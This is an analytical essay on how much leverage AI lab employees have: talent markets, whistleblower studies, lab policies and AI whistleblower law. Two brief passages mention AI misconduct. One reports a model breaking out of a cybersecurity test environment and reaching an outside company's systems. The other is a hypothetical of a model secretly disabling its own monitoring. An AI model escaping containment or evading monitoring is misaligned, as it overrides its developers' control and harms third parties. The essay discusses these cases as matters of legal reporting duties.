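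People often hear about jobs from former colleagues, so *Outside Options, Bargaining, and Wages* (Caldwell and Harmon, 2019) studied what happened to Danish workers when firms that employed their former colleagues began hiring. Ten extra openings made a worker about 15 percent more likely to change jobs that month and raised average earnings by about $50 over the year. The average is small because most people did not renegotiate. The effect was twice as large for professionals as for technicians, and nearly five times as large as for the least skilled. *Wage Posting or Wage Bargaining?* found a similar pattern among people with two jobs. When the second job paid more, only people in the top quarter of earners got a raise in the first job. The lowest-paid quarter got no significant raise but became more likely to leave the first job.

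Outside offers give skilled people leverage, usually worth a few percent of their pay. A safety demand is harder to win, because an employer can offer a small raise but often can't grant only part of a safety demand.

### The market for AI researchers in 2025 and 2026

AI labs pay their leading researchers far more than the employers in those studies could. In mid-2025 Meta began hiring for a new group, Meta Superintelligence Labs, with packages worth up to $300 million over four years, according to a Wired report cited in *Meta Lures Talent With Sky-High Pay*. A Meta spokesperson called such statements false. OpenAI had lost staff to Meta and began to improve its own pay. Fortune (2025) relayed reports that some top OpenAI researchers earned over $10 million a year. When OpenAI's former chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, tried to recruit its staff for a startup, the company reportedly offered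 those it wanted to keep retention bonuses of more than $2 million and equity worth over $20 million. OpenAI also dropped the six-month wait for new employees' first shares, which it had earlier cut from twelve months, according to AllMind AI.

Even so, people kept leaving. Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI and DeepMind are losing engineers to Anthropic*, reports figures from the venture capital firm SignalFire on employees hired in the previous two years. Anthropic had kept 80 percent of them, Google DeepMind 78 percent, OpenAI 67 percent and Meta 64 percent. Engineers were eight times as likely to move from OpenAI to Anthropic as the other way, and the ratio for DeepMind was nearly eleven to one. Anthropic's rapid growth, as well as its appeal, probably contributed to these ratios.

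New companies backed by billions of dollars have had trouble keeping people too. Thinking Machines Lab, founded by OpenAI's former chief technology officer, Mira Murati, raised about $2 billion in 2025. One co-founder, Andrew Tulloch, left for Meta later that year. In January 2026 two more co-founders, Barret Zoph and Luke Metz, returned to OpenAI with another early member of the team. Kahn and Goldman (2026) suggest several likely reasons in *Wave of defections from former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati’s $12 billion startup*, none of which concerned safety. Established labs could offer more cash, more computing power and shares that staff might soon be able to sell, and unclear product plans had frustrated some employees.

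The two companies disagreed about how Zoph left. Murati reportedly told staff that her company had dismissed him for "unethical conduct". Fidji Simo, a senior OpenAI executive, wrote that Zoph had told Murati two days earlier that he was considering leaving, and that OpenAI did not share the concerns about him. If Simo's account is complete, employees can be fired just for saying they might leave.

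Google has lost some of its most valuable researchers. In 2024 it paid $2.7 billion to bring back Noam Shazeer, who helped invent the design behind modern language models. Mint's *The desperate hunt for AI computing power is upending Silicon Valley* reports that less than two years later, Shazeer told one of his teams that Google had cut its computing power in favour of another project. He left for OpenAI in June 2026. *Google Loses Two Top AI Researchers To OpenAI & Anthropic* (Southern, 2026) reports that John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for his work at DeepMind on predicting the shapes of proteins, announced a move to Anthropic in the same week.

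Shazeer's case suggests that a high price doesn't prove an employee has power. Google paid more for him than almost any employer has ever paid for an employee, yet it still gave the computers to someone else. It isn't known whether Shazeer threatened to resign over this, or whether Google believed he might.

In August 2026 Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, left with three senior colleagues to start a company called Discovery Loop. Google tried hard to keep them, according to *年薪千万不如估值百亿，AI大神“看不上”大厂* (万, 2026). When that failed, it planned to invest in the new company and supply it with cloud computing, which would recover part of the loss. Google's parent, Alphabet, lost $186 billion in market value that day, according to a source cited in VietTimes' *Từ Google, Meta đến OpenAI*. Traders may also have been reacting to other news, so the drop is a poor estimate of what the four were worth.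 An Axios report, relayed by 万, is better evidence of the harm to Google. It said low morale and lost staff had contributed to a delay in Google's model Gemini 3.5 Pro.

Chinese labs compete in the same way for less money. *Senior AI Talent Leaves China's Tech Giants in Wave of 100-Plus Moves* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) reports that more than 100 senior engineers and executives left China's large internet firms in the year to late 2026, and that top specialists earned up to 20 million yuan (about $2.8 million) a year. Nearly 70 technical specialists left one ByteDance unit, and about 30 of them went to Tencent. A recruiter estimated that only about a dozen Chinese companies could still afford to spend heavily on pre-training, the first and most expensive stage of building a language model. Specialists in pre-training therefore have fewer employers to choose from, even if their skills are rare.

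Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the Chinese lab DeepSeek, has called keeping the team stable the company's biggest risk and the one interest it can't compromise on. He says much of what the company does is meant to keep the team together. According to 万, DeepSeek tries to do this by setting no performance targets, leaving staff about half the day for research of their own choosing, granting share options and making major decisions by consensus. These are concessions on working conditions, and perhaps on control over strategy, made before anyone threatens to leave. DeepSeek has still lost several core researchers.

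Employers can also make departures less useful to competitors. Google DeepMind reportedly uses non-compete clauses to stop some researchers from joining a rival for six to twelve months, on full pay. By the time such a researcher starts a new job, some of what they know is out of date. This weakens a threat to join a competitor, but not a threat to stop working.

### Whether safety researchers have the same power

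The largest reported offers have gone to people who build models or lead those who do. Sceptics argue that safety researchers have much less market power, and perhaps none. Safety teams use computing power that other teams want and sometimes slow down releases, so an executive racing against other labs may see their departure as a benefit. In the strongest version of the argument, labs pay for safety research mainly to please star researchers who train models and would be unhappy working somewhere without it. The stars then have the leverage, and a safety team can insist on something only if enough star researchers would leave over it.

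Rival labs hire safety researchers. VietTimes counts more than 15 former key employees of OpenAI in important positions at Anthropic by June 2026, seven of whom had worked on safety. These moves show that safety researchers can find other work, but not that OpenAI suffered much when they left. A safety researcher at OpenAI who wants a more cautious employer can go to Anthropic, but one who loses faith in Anthropic may not prefer any other frontier lab.

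The sceptics are probably right about the average safety researcher but wrong about some individuals. A lab that has promised certain tests to customers or governments needs people who can run them, and some safety researchers also have skills that are valuable in training models. Counteroffers would be good evidence either way. If labs offered departing safety staff close to what they offer people who train models, the sceptics' argument would be doubtful. Press accounts describe the recipients of retention bonuses only as "top researchers", so it is unclear whether they include safety staff.

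### Candidates who decline and say why

People a lab wants to hire can have leverage before they start. By the time a lab makes an offer, it has spent time and money choosing that person and would have to begin again if they declined. A candidate can ask for a published safety plan, a policy that protects whistleblowers, or better staffing of the team that works on alignment (making AI systems do what people intend). They can say that the answer will affect their decision. If they decline, they can tell the recruiter why, and managers may notice when several good candidates give the same reason.

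Candidates risk less than employees do. They have no unvested shares at the lab, no manager there who can punish them, and often another job to go to, so a threat to decline is easy to believe. The lab may withdraw the offer, but someone who would have declined anyway doesn't lose much. In the bargaining model, candidates have a high probability of carrying out the threat, but the employer's loss is small because the lab does not yet depend on them.

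Employers are used to negotiating job offers. Among the German workers whom Caldwell and colleagues surveyed, about a third asked for more after the first salary offer, and about half of those who asked got an increase. Nearly all firms were willing to adjust pay when they were struggling to fill a job. It is much less certain that employers would be as flexible about policy. There are anecdotes about candidates who won safety concessions from AI labs this way, but no systematic evidence. A recruiter can approve a higher salary but can't change how the company decides on releases, so repeated refusals by candidates are more likely to influence policy than a single one. A candidate also has less influence after accepting, and a promise made during hiring is hard to enforce.

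### Shares that make leaving expensive

Unvested shares give a researcher a reason to stay. Suppose a lab grants someone $20 million in shares that vest evenly over four years. If they resign after one year, they give up $15 million. A manager who knows this may doubt any threat they make to quit over a policy.

Unvested shares restrain some researchers more than others, because a rival can pay for what a new employee gives up. *Big AI Lures Talent With Huge Pay* reports that Meta's offers in 2025 included such compensation. A researcher who leaves for a competitor may lose nothing, while one who resigns in protest and joins a university or a charity would probably lose the full $15 million. The shares therefore most restrain people who object to the whole AI race and don't want to work for any of the labs.

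A coming stock-market listing makes resigning more costly, because an employee who leaves a few months before they can sell their shares may miss the largest payment of their life. In January 2026, Kahn and Goldman thought that talk of going public within a year or two was helping OpenAI and Anthropic attract staff from younger companies. OpenAI had filed confidentially for a listing by June, according to 钛媒体's *三天内连失两位传奇* (2026), and Anthropic listed its shares in November.

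Staff can become more willing to quit once they have sold enough shares to live without the salary, though companies usually make them wait some months after a listing before selling. Their threats to quit may therefore be weakest shortly before a listing and stronger a year or two later, unless the company keeps granting new shares, as most technology companies do.

Some people leave in spite of the cost. According to ynet's *מה באמת קורה בתעשיית ה-AI*, an Anthropic researcher resigned in September 2026, two months before his shares were due to vest, and published a warning about the industry. Supporters cited the timing as evidence that he was sincere. An insincere person would be unlikely to give up a large sum, so unvested shares make resignations rarer but more convincing. Such a resignation may also change what executives believe about the next employee who makes a similar threat.

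### When AI does the research

All of these estimates assume that a lab needs people to do its research. By late 2026 AI systems wrote most of the code at the leading labs and did a growing share of the research. If this continues, each resignation should harm a lab less. A lab whose systems can do 40 percent of a junior safety researcher's job needs fewer junior safety researchers, and a threat to leave carries less weight as that percentage rises. On this view, staff have only a short time to win lasting commitments before power passes to those who control the computers and the capital.

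The opposing argument is that partial automation makes the remaining people more valuable for a while. Suppose a project needs 90 days of coding and experiments, plus ten days for a senior researcher to decide what to try and judge the results. A lab can complete three or four such projects a year. If AI makes the coding and experiments ten times faster, each project takes 19 days, more than half of which need the senior researcher, and the lab can complete about 19 a year. If nobody else can do the senior researcher's work, the lab loses about 19 projects if this person is gone for a year, instead of fewer than four.

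Only a few senior researchers have this extra leverage. The engineers who used to write the code have less, and some may learn to do the senior researchers' job, which would make those researchers easier to replace too. A small group can organise more easily than a large one, but a lab can also afford to pay a few people a great deal to stay. Their leverage lasts only until AI can choose and judge research as well as they can, when losing them would suddenly do the lab less harm.

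Both arguments could therefore be right, one after the other. Executives who expect this have a reason to make promises now and delay keeping them, since they may not have to once the staff are replaceable. Insiders who expect it should prefer concessions that are hard to reverse, such as a change to the company's charter.

Current evidence fits the second argument for the most senior people. AI was already doing much of the routine work when Google tried to keep Dean's group and Liang worried about DeepSeek's team. The first argument may already apply to junior staff. Fortune noted in 2025 that the market looked much less favourable for junior engineers than for the elite, though automation is only one possible cause.

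Several developments would help to tell the two apart.

| What to watch | If staff are losing leverage | If the remaining staff are becoming more valuable |
|---|---|---|
| Counteroffers to senior researchers who resign | They become smaller and rarer. | They grow, but fewer people get them. |
| Schedules after important departures | Releases go ahead on time. | Releases slip by more than they used to. |
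| Vacancies | Labs leave posts empty while output grows. | Labs compete harder to fill a few posts. |
| Demands from small groups of senior staff | Labs refuse requests they would once have negotiated. | Five people win what once took hundreds. |

Pay alone is a poor guide to how much a lab loses when researchers leave. A lab whose revenue is growing quickly may pay its researchers more even as it needs them less, and it may bid for a famous scientist mainly to keep that person away from a rival. Delays are more informative because they measure the lab's loss directly. The delay to Gemini 3.5 Pro suggests that in mid-2026 departures could still slow one of the best-equipped labs in the world, although staff losses were only part of the reason.

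## Studies and surveys of whistleblowers

Whistleblowing means disclosing suspected wrongdoing or danger to someone able to act on it, inside or outside the company. Economists have mostly studied it in cases of corporate fraud, where they can count fines and court records. Their work helps to estimate how much the employer and the insider each lose from a disclosure, both of which are inputs to the bargaining model.

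### Who exposes corporate fraud

Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, examined all reported frauds at large US companies between 1996 and 2004, a little over 200 cases, and identified who revealed each one. According to a 2007 draft, employees revealed 19 percent of the frauds, industry regulators 16 percent, auditors and the media 14 percent each, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial regulator, only 6 percent.

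Employees therefore matter a great deal, but most of those who could have spoken stayed silent. Fulcrum Inquiry (2007) points out that several employees at each of these companies knew about at least part of the fraud. The sample also leaves out frauds that nobody exposed. The three economists later estimated that about 15 percent of large listed US companies engaged in fraud during those years.

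Money makes employees more willing to come forward. People who expose fraud against the US government can receive a share of the money it recovers. Employees exposed 38 percent of the frauds where such rewards were available, compared with 18 percent elsewhere. Dyck and colleagues found no increase in frivolous lawsuits, which critics of rewards worry about.

### What a disclosure costs the company

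*Whistleblowers and Outcomes of Financial Misrepresentation Enforcement Actions* (Call, Martin and colleagues, 2018) matched a US government list of employees' allegations with every enforcement action for financial misrepresentation. According to the law firm Scarinci Hollenbeck, the data covered 1,133 companies between 1978 and 2012, and 145 of them had at least one whistleblower complaint. When a whistleblower was involved, companies and their employees paid higher penalties, and guilty executives went to prison for longer.

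Compliance Week's *Study* reports that, in an early draft, the effect was a 30 percent increase in penalties and a near doubling of prison sentences. JD Supra puts the total extra penalties in the draft at more than $16 billion. That averages about $110 million for each of the 145 cases, though a few enormous penalties may account for much of the total.

These figures adjust for the number and type of violations, but whistleblowers may still be more likely to come forward in the worst cases. Regulators took action against every company in the sample, with or without a whistleblower, so the study measures how much a whistleblower adds to an existing case. A company that would otherwise have escaped notice has more to lose from a whistleblower, since it would face the whole penalty.

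Fines are only part of what whistleblowing can cost a company. According to a review by IZA World of Labor, share prices tend to fall when whistleblowers go to the media, and shareholders may then sue. Google and Meta have long faced this risk, and Anthropic now faces it too.

### What it costs the employee

An employer retaliates when it dismisses, demotes or otherwise harms someone for speaking up. Dyck and colleagues found that 82 percent of the employee whistleblowers they could identify in fraud cases alleged that the company had fired them, pushed them into resigning or significantly changed their duties.

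This figure, probably the most quoted on retaliation, is a poor estimate of the risk to someone who raises a concern at work. It is based on about forty people at most, all of whom helped expose major frauds. It also counts retaliation they alleged, which their employers may have disputed. Researchers would seldom have learned of people who reported a problem and kept their jobs without trouble.

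In *How Costly is Whistleblowing?*, Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos followed a larger group, employees who had filed lawsuits under the False Claims Act, the US law that rewards people for exposing fraud against the government. They used a professional networking site and background checks to see what became of the employees. Rank-and-file staff bore most of the financial cost of speaking up, while middle and senior managers seemed to suffer little. Whistleblowers could expect a reward of about $140,000.

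That would mean little to many people at a frontier lab. The researcher in the earlier vesting example would give up $15 million in unvested shares by leaving, more than a hundred times as much. The difference between ranks may matter more, because junior staff have little leverage apart from disclosure and also suffer most for disclosing.

### Whether fear of disclosure changes conduct

Most whistleblowers first try to get the problem fixed internally. AIWI's *AI Companies* cites the SEC's 2021 report to Congress, which found that about three-quarters of whistleblower award recipients had first raised the matter inside their organisations. But award recipients don't include people whose employers fixed the problem after an internal complaint, so the figure can't show how often such complaints are enough.

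In *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, Stubben and Welch (2020) analysed nearly two million internal reports from over 1,000 listed US companies. The data came from NAVEX Global, which runs reporting hotlines for more than half of the Fortune 500, according to Ethical Systems' *New Evidence in Favor of Active Internal Whistleblowing*. Companies whose staff filed more reports had fewer material lawsuits and government fines, and paid smaller amounts.

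One explanation is that managers used the reports to correct problems before they became expensive. Another is that well-run companies both receive more reports, because their staff expect managers to listen, and get into less trouble for other reasons. The study can't fully separate these explanations. It also can't show whether managers acted because they agreed with a complaint or because they feared it would otherwise reach a regulator.

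Nobody has measured well whether companies act differently because they fear disclosure. Researchers can study only the misconduct that someone detects. If stronger protection for whistleblowers led companies to commit less fraud but employees to expose more of what remained, the number of known frauds might rise even though the policy was working. Laboratory experiments avoid this problem, but their participants have much less at stake than an executive deciding whether to release a model.

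This is a large gap, because leverage depends on threats. The fraud studies give some idea of how much an employer loses if an insider carries out a threat, but not of how often employers give in to prevent it.

### What lab employees know and fear

The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a non-profit based in Berlin, has surveyed staff at frontier labs about speaking up. It sent separate links for each company to people in its network and later added a public call for responses. It collected no names. Its founder, Karl Koch, described the results in 2025 in The Cognitive Revolution's *The AI Whistleblower Initiative*:

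- About half of the respondents had little confidence in their own ability to judge whether something they had seen was a serious risk.
- None was confident that the government would understand a report or act on it.
- More than 90 percent could not name an organisation that supports whistleblowers.
- About 55 percent did not know of the internal whistleblowing policies their companies claimed to have, or where to find them.

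Koch gave percentages but not the number of respondents, and people in AIWI's network are unlikely to be typical of lab staff. They may distrust their employers more than their colleagues do. They have probably thought more about whistleblowing than most people, so ignorance of the policies could be more common than the survey suggests.

The respondents' comments, some of which AIWI has published, help explain why they avoid official channels. One expected "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation like termination". Another felt uncomfortable even asking about the company's procedures. A former insider said managers would automatically learn if someone had attended training on internal whistleblowing. A good written policy won't make much difference if employees think they will be seen as troublemakers for reading up on their rights.

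AIWI has since designed a more careful survey with Coventry University for staff at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft AI, OpenAI and xAI. To exclude impostors without identifying respondents, AIWI recruits through verified routes and asks trivial questions that only people in the industry are likely to get right.

*AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that 82 percent of the AI workers surveyed by Movchan Agency had kept quiet about a safety, capability or accuracy concern in an internal meeting because speaking up felt professionally risky. (The match with the 82 percent in the fraud study is a coincidence.) More than half had done so more than once. Asked why, 42 percent cited fear of being blacklisted in the industry, and 40 percent cited fear of losing shares or vesting.

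"AI workers" is a broad group, and the question covered doubts about accuracy as well as danger, so these figures don't measure how many people at frontier labs are hiding serious safety concerns. The reasons people gave are more useful. They fit the prediction that unvested shares discourage threats, and the fear of a blacklist suggests that some employees don't think a job at a rival lab would protect them.

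Fear of reporting is also common outside AI. In a survey of more than 1,000 Americans for Outten & Golden's *National Survey Signals Workplace Ethics Are Near an Inflection Point* (2026), one-third said fear of the consequences would stop them from reporting misconduct. The law firm represents whistleblowers, so it has an interest in the subject.

### How the labs' policies compare

When AIWI began campaigning in mid-2025 for companies to publish their whistleblowing policies, five of the six companies it was following had not done so, according to *Call on AI companies*. The exception, OpenAI, had published its policy only after a public dispute over its exit agreements. Anthropic has since published one. Labs competing for the same staff may have noticed the campaign, but new laws were also pushing them to publish their policies.

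The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) compares nine companies. The institute, a non-profit that campaigns on large-scale risks, rated each whistleblowing policy from 0 to 10 on 29 criteria taken mainly from international standards. It gave no marks where it had no information, so a low score can mean that a policy is bad or that the company hasn't disclosed it.

| | Anthropic | Google | OpenAI | Meta | xAI |
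|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting channels and who may use them | 8 | 6 | 8 | 7 | 3 |
| Protection from retaliation | 7 | 8 | 7 | 6 | 1 |
| Investigations | 3 | 5 | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| Checks on whether the system works | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Provisions specific to AI safety | 10 | 9 | 6 | 8 | 0 |
| **Overall** | **5.7** | **5.6** | **5.4** | **4.7** | **1.0** |
| Main evidence | Published policy | Company's survey answers | Published policy | Harassment policy and survey answers | Survey answers from 2025 |

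Alibaba and Mistral scored 0.5, and DeepSeek and Z.ai scored zero. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have the three highest scores, which are almost equal. Outsiders can read the policies at Anthropic and OpenAI, but Google's score depends largely on what the company told the institute. AIWI cites an earlier evaluation of more than 70 companies in the Netherlands, in which Google ranked among the bottom three.

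One rating covers whether a company protects employees who responsibly go to the media when other channels have failed or the danger is imminent. Google received full marks, OpenAI received 5, and Anthropic and Meta received zero. An employee's threat to go public is less believable when the company's policy protects only reports to managers and regulators.

Anthropic got full marks for letting anonymous employees exchange messages with investigators, and no other company scored above 2. Such a channel could let someone press for a change, and check whether it has happened, without executives knowing whom to punish. Many insiders may want anonymity. AIWI has collected 22 accounts of people speaking up at frontier labs and large technology companies, and 16 of them are anonymous.

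OpenAI's whistleblowing policy has improved in at least one respect. In Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025), the company said it had no set timetable for responding to reports. By 2026 it promised to acknowledge a report within seven days and give an update within 30. The change is more likely due to California's SB 53, a frontier AI law that requires monthly updates for certain safety reports, than to pressure from staff.

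Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* criticises OpenAI for running its whistleblowing channels through its legal team, which would also have to defend the company against a whistleblower. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that its board and human resources department also have roles, and that investigators can look into senior management and hire outside experts without approval.

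None of the nine companies got credit for monitoring whistleblowers for retaliation over the following year, or for measuring whether reports lead to anything. By contrast, AIWI cites a 2024 study of 70 Dutch companies in which 54 percent published statistics on whistleblowing cases. A company's practice can differ widely from its policy. Meta had the fourth-best policy in the index, yet it has enforced a non-disparagement clause, which forbids criticism of the company, against a former director, who faces a $50,000 fine for each breach.

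The Future of Life Institute suggests an anonymous survey as a test, which a lab would pass if at least 70 percent of its staff agreed that they can raise safety concerns without fear. If labs published the results every year, job candidates could compare them before accepting an offer.

### Why AI complaints differ from fraud

Fraud is illegal, and it usually leaves false accounts, invoices or emails. A regulator can check these and fine the company. Many people at AI labs instead want to complain about a lawful decision to release a model that they think will turn out to be dangerous. Their evidence may be a test result that colleagues interpret differently, or a forecast that nobody can check yet.

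In a 2024 open letter, current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind argued that "ordinary whistleblower protections are insufficient" (quoted in Bullock and Arnold, 2025). *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) gives a more recent example, in which an OpenAI model broke out of its test environment during a cybersecurity test and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It is unclear whether US law would have protected an employee who had foreseen this and warned the government.

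The difference also affects bargaining. If a lab has broken no rule, an insider's evidence can't increase a fine, and there may be no reward for coming forward. The $110 million average from the fraud cases therefore can't be used to estimate what a lab would lose over a lawful release. The lab may still lose customers and recruits or face new regulation, which for some disclosures could cost more than a fine. But executives will find these losses harder to predict, and can more easily persuade themselves that the public will side with them.

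Some AI complaints resemble fraud. A lab may mislead investors about what a model can do, hide test results from outside evaluators or break its own published safety rules. In such cases an insider can compare a document with what the lab promised, so the fraud studies are more relevant. Koch described a Google employee who lost their job after raising concerns about research misconduct. The employee happened to have used the word "fraud" in emails, which helped them claim legal protection, and Google eventually settled.

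Insiders can measure a lab against its published safety rules, but the lab can rewrite them. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned earlier pledges to pause on their own if their models approached certain danger thresholds. An employee who objects to a release under the new rules may be unable to show that the company has broken any promise.

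A manager can dismiss someone for complaining about lawful conduct as easily as for exposing a crime, and the employee may have fewer legal defences. Employees who complain about lawful conduct may therefore face as much retaliation as fraud whistleblowers while posing less of a threat to the employer.

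## What laws and contracts allow an insider to threaten

Most employees in the United States work "at will", which means their employer can dismiss them for any reason the law does not forbid. They can also leave whenever they like, so a threat to resign needs no special legal protection. A threat to disclose is riskier, because the insider needs a law that protects the disclosure and has to make the threat in a way that is not itself a crime.

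### California's SB 53

The best-known law written for AI insiders is California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53. It took effect on 1 January 2026, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). It applies to companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", which sets out how they manage catastrophic risks.

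LawAI's legal analysis *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* found in January 2026 that only OpenAI and xAI were publicly known to have crossed the computing threshold, and that only OpenAI also met the revenue test. Other companies may have crossed the computing threshold since, but labs don't always publish how much computing power they use, so some employees may not know whether the Act applies to their employer.

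Any employee can report a violation of the statute reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), because California's general whistleblower law, Labor Code section 1102.5, already protects reports of illegal conduct. Only a "covered employee", meaning someone "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents", is protected for reporting a catastrophic danger that breaks no law.

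It is unclear how many people that covers. LawAI's broad reading covers anyone who works on information security, while the narrow reading covers only part of the safety team. Neither covers contractors, although labs often hire them to test models for dangerous behaviour.

A danger qualifies if it could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of the following:

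- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- escape the control of its developer or user.

These conditions exclude a cyberattack that a person directs, however large, and hundreds of deaths spread over separate incidents. The Act also excludes lawful activity by the federal government, so it does not help an employee who objects to a lawful military contract.

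A covered employee may report to California's Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager, or a covered colleague with the power to investigate or correct the problem. Journalists are not on the list. The Attorney General may pass a report to the Governor, the Legislature or other agencies, but reports are exempt from the state's public records law. The public will see only anonymised annual summaries, starting in 2027.

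Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel for covered employees and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. Directors and officers must receive the reports and the company's responses at least quarterly, unless the report accuses them. An insider can therefore bring a concern to the board without threatening anyone. But an employee needs only good faith to use the channel and "reasonable cause" to claim protection from retaliation. Someone who reports in good faith but without reasonable cause could lose their anonymity and have no claim under SB 53.

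An employee who suffers retaliation for making a report can sue. They must first show that the report contributed to how the company treated them. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have treated them the same way without the report. A judge can order the company to stop the retaliation while the case continues, and to pay the employee's legal fees if the employee wins.

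The public penalties are much weaker. LawAI points out that the state's fine for retaliating is at most $10,000, which is 0.002 percent of the revenue threshold for a "large" developer. Breaking the Act's other rules can cost a large developer up to $1 million per violation. In the earlier worked example, a two-month delay cost the lab $200 million, so it would never wait just to avoid the fine. The agencies that receive reports also have no clear power to stop a dangerous project that breaks no law. The strength of a threat to report under SB 53 therefore depends mainly on what else might follow, such as a lawsuit, an investigation or bad publicity.

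### New York, Illinois and Europe

New York's frontier AI law, the RAISE Act, imposes duties that are due to begin in January 2027. It contains no separate protection for whistleblowers, so insiders rely on section 740 of the state's Labor Law, which covers current and former employees and many individual contractors. Section 740 protects reports of illegal conduct and of any "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety, with no minimum number of deaths. Employees must try to tell their employer before going to a public body, except in emergencies and a few other cases. Courts can order reinstatement, back pay and, for wilful retaliation, punitive damages.

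Illinois also has a frontier safety law. Its general Whistleblower Act, under amendments in effect since 2025, protects employees who tell a government agency or a supervisor about illegal conduct or a substantial and specific danger. Remedies include reinstatement and back pay.

The EU's Whistleblower Directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since 2 August 2026, under Article 87 of the Act. It protects employees, contractors, job applicants and former staff, as well as relatives who might suffer retaliation at work. They can report inside the company or to an authority, including the EU's AI Office. If they later suffer harm, the employer has to prove that it was unrelated to the report.

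The Directive also protects some disclosures to the public, which SB 53 does not. An insider can go to the press if official reports have brought no appropriate action in time. They can do so at once if they reasonably believe that the public is in imminent danger, or that an authority would probably do nothing or expose them to retaliation. These protections work through each member state's employment law, so they would probably not help an engineer in San Francisco. British law applies to Google DeepMind's staff in London and covers disclosures about danger to any individual's health or safety.

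### Federal law and the bill in Congress

No US federal law specifically protects AI whistleblowers, but securities law can help if a company may have misled investors. Rule 21F-17 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) forbids anyone from impeding reports to the SEC of possible securities violations, including by threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. The rule also applies to private companies. In 2023 the SEC fined Monolith Resources, a private energy company, $225,000 because its exit agreements made departing staff give up whistleblower rewards. At listed companies, which now include Anthropic, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act also forbids retaliation for reporting suspected securities fraud, even to a manager.

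Another federal law, section 1833(b) of Title 18 of the US Code, gives people immunity under trade-secret law for revealing a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. An insider can therefore show a lawyer the evidence before deciding what to do. The immunity does not cover disclosures to journalists or evidence of a danger that breaks no law, and courts have not settled how far it blocks a claim for breach of contract.

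The proposed AI Whistleblower Protection Act would fill some of these gaps. It would cover current and former employees and contractors (The Legal 500, *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders*, 2026). They could report security weaknesses, breaches of federal law on AI, and a company's failure to respond properly to a specific danger to the public. They could report to Congress, the Justice Department or their own boss, among others (Legisletter, *S. 1792*). Anyone who suffered retaliation could complain to the Labor Department, and sue if it did not act. Remedies would include reinstatement and double back pay, and no contract could waive these rights (Congress.wiki, *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*).

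Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, warn that even this bill could leave out evaluators whom labs hire to test their models, and employees who report violations of state AI laws.

Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the bill in May 2025 and tried to pass it without a full debate in late September 2026. It was still pending in early November and will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the session ends in early January. Democrats will then control both chambers. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that they are eager to investigate AI companies and suggests that states may act faster than Congress.

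Congress could also weaken the legal protections insiders already have. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published a draft bill that combined whistleblower protection with a three-year freeze on state laws about how companies build AI (Broadband Breakfast, *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft*, 2026). They later split the draft into 11 bills. Trahan's office said the plan would replace the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois with federal rules (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). If Congress adopted the freeze without the whistleblower protection, employees in California could lose much of what SB 53 gave them.

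### Three invented complaints

Suppose a large developer's model secretly disables the software monitoring it during ordinary internal work, and managers decide to tell nobody. If the deception materially increases catastrophic risk, SB 53 gives the company 15 days to report it to the state. After that, any employee can report the company's failure. If the model had instead broken out of a test environment without deceiving anyone, the company would normally have to report it only if somebody died or was injured, or if the damage exceeded $1 billion. An employee who wanted to expose a near miss might therefore find that the company had no duty to report it.

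In the second case, a lab has promised that outside experts will test every model before release, and then skips the test. If the promise is in a large developer's frontier AI framework, breaking it violates SB 53 and any employee can report it. If the chief executive made the promise in an interview, the employee would have to show that it was materially false or misleading. A sincere promise that the company later abandoned probably would not qualify. The company can also remove the promise from its framework if it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days.

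The third lab starts a training run that breaks no rule but that its own researchers consider reckless. SB 53 protects a safety researcher at a covered company who reports this, if they have reasonable cause to believe that the danger meets the Act's definition. A colleague who builds the model may understand the danger better but might have no protection.

| Complaint | California, under SB 53 | New York's general law | EU | Proposed federal Act |
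|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concealed incident | Any employee, if the company had to report it | Yes, if it shows a specific public danger or a breach of law | Yes, if the AI Act requires a report | Only if it involves a security weakness, a breach of federal law or a neglected danger |
| Broken safety commitment | Any employee, if it is in the framework | Same test | Only if it also breaks the AI Act | Same test |
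| Lawful but reckless training run | Covered employees only | Yes, if the danger is specific and substantial | Perhaps, as a failure to manage systemic risk | Yes, if the company has failed to respond to a specific danger |

### When a threat to disclose becomes extortion

An employee may lawfully report a crime or ask for a promotion, but demanding the promotion in exchange for not reporting the crime can be extortion.

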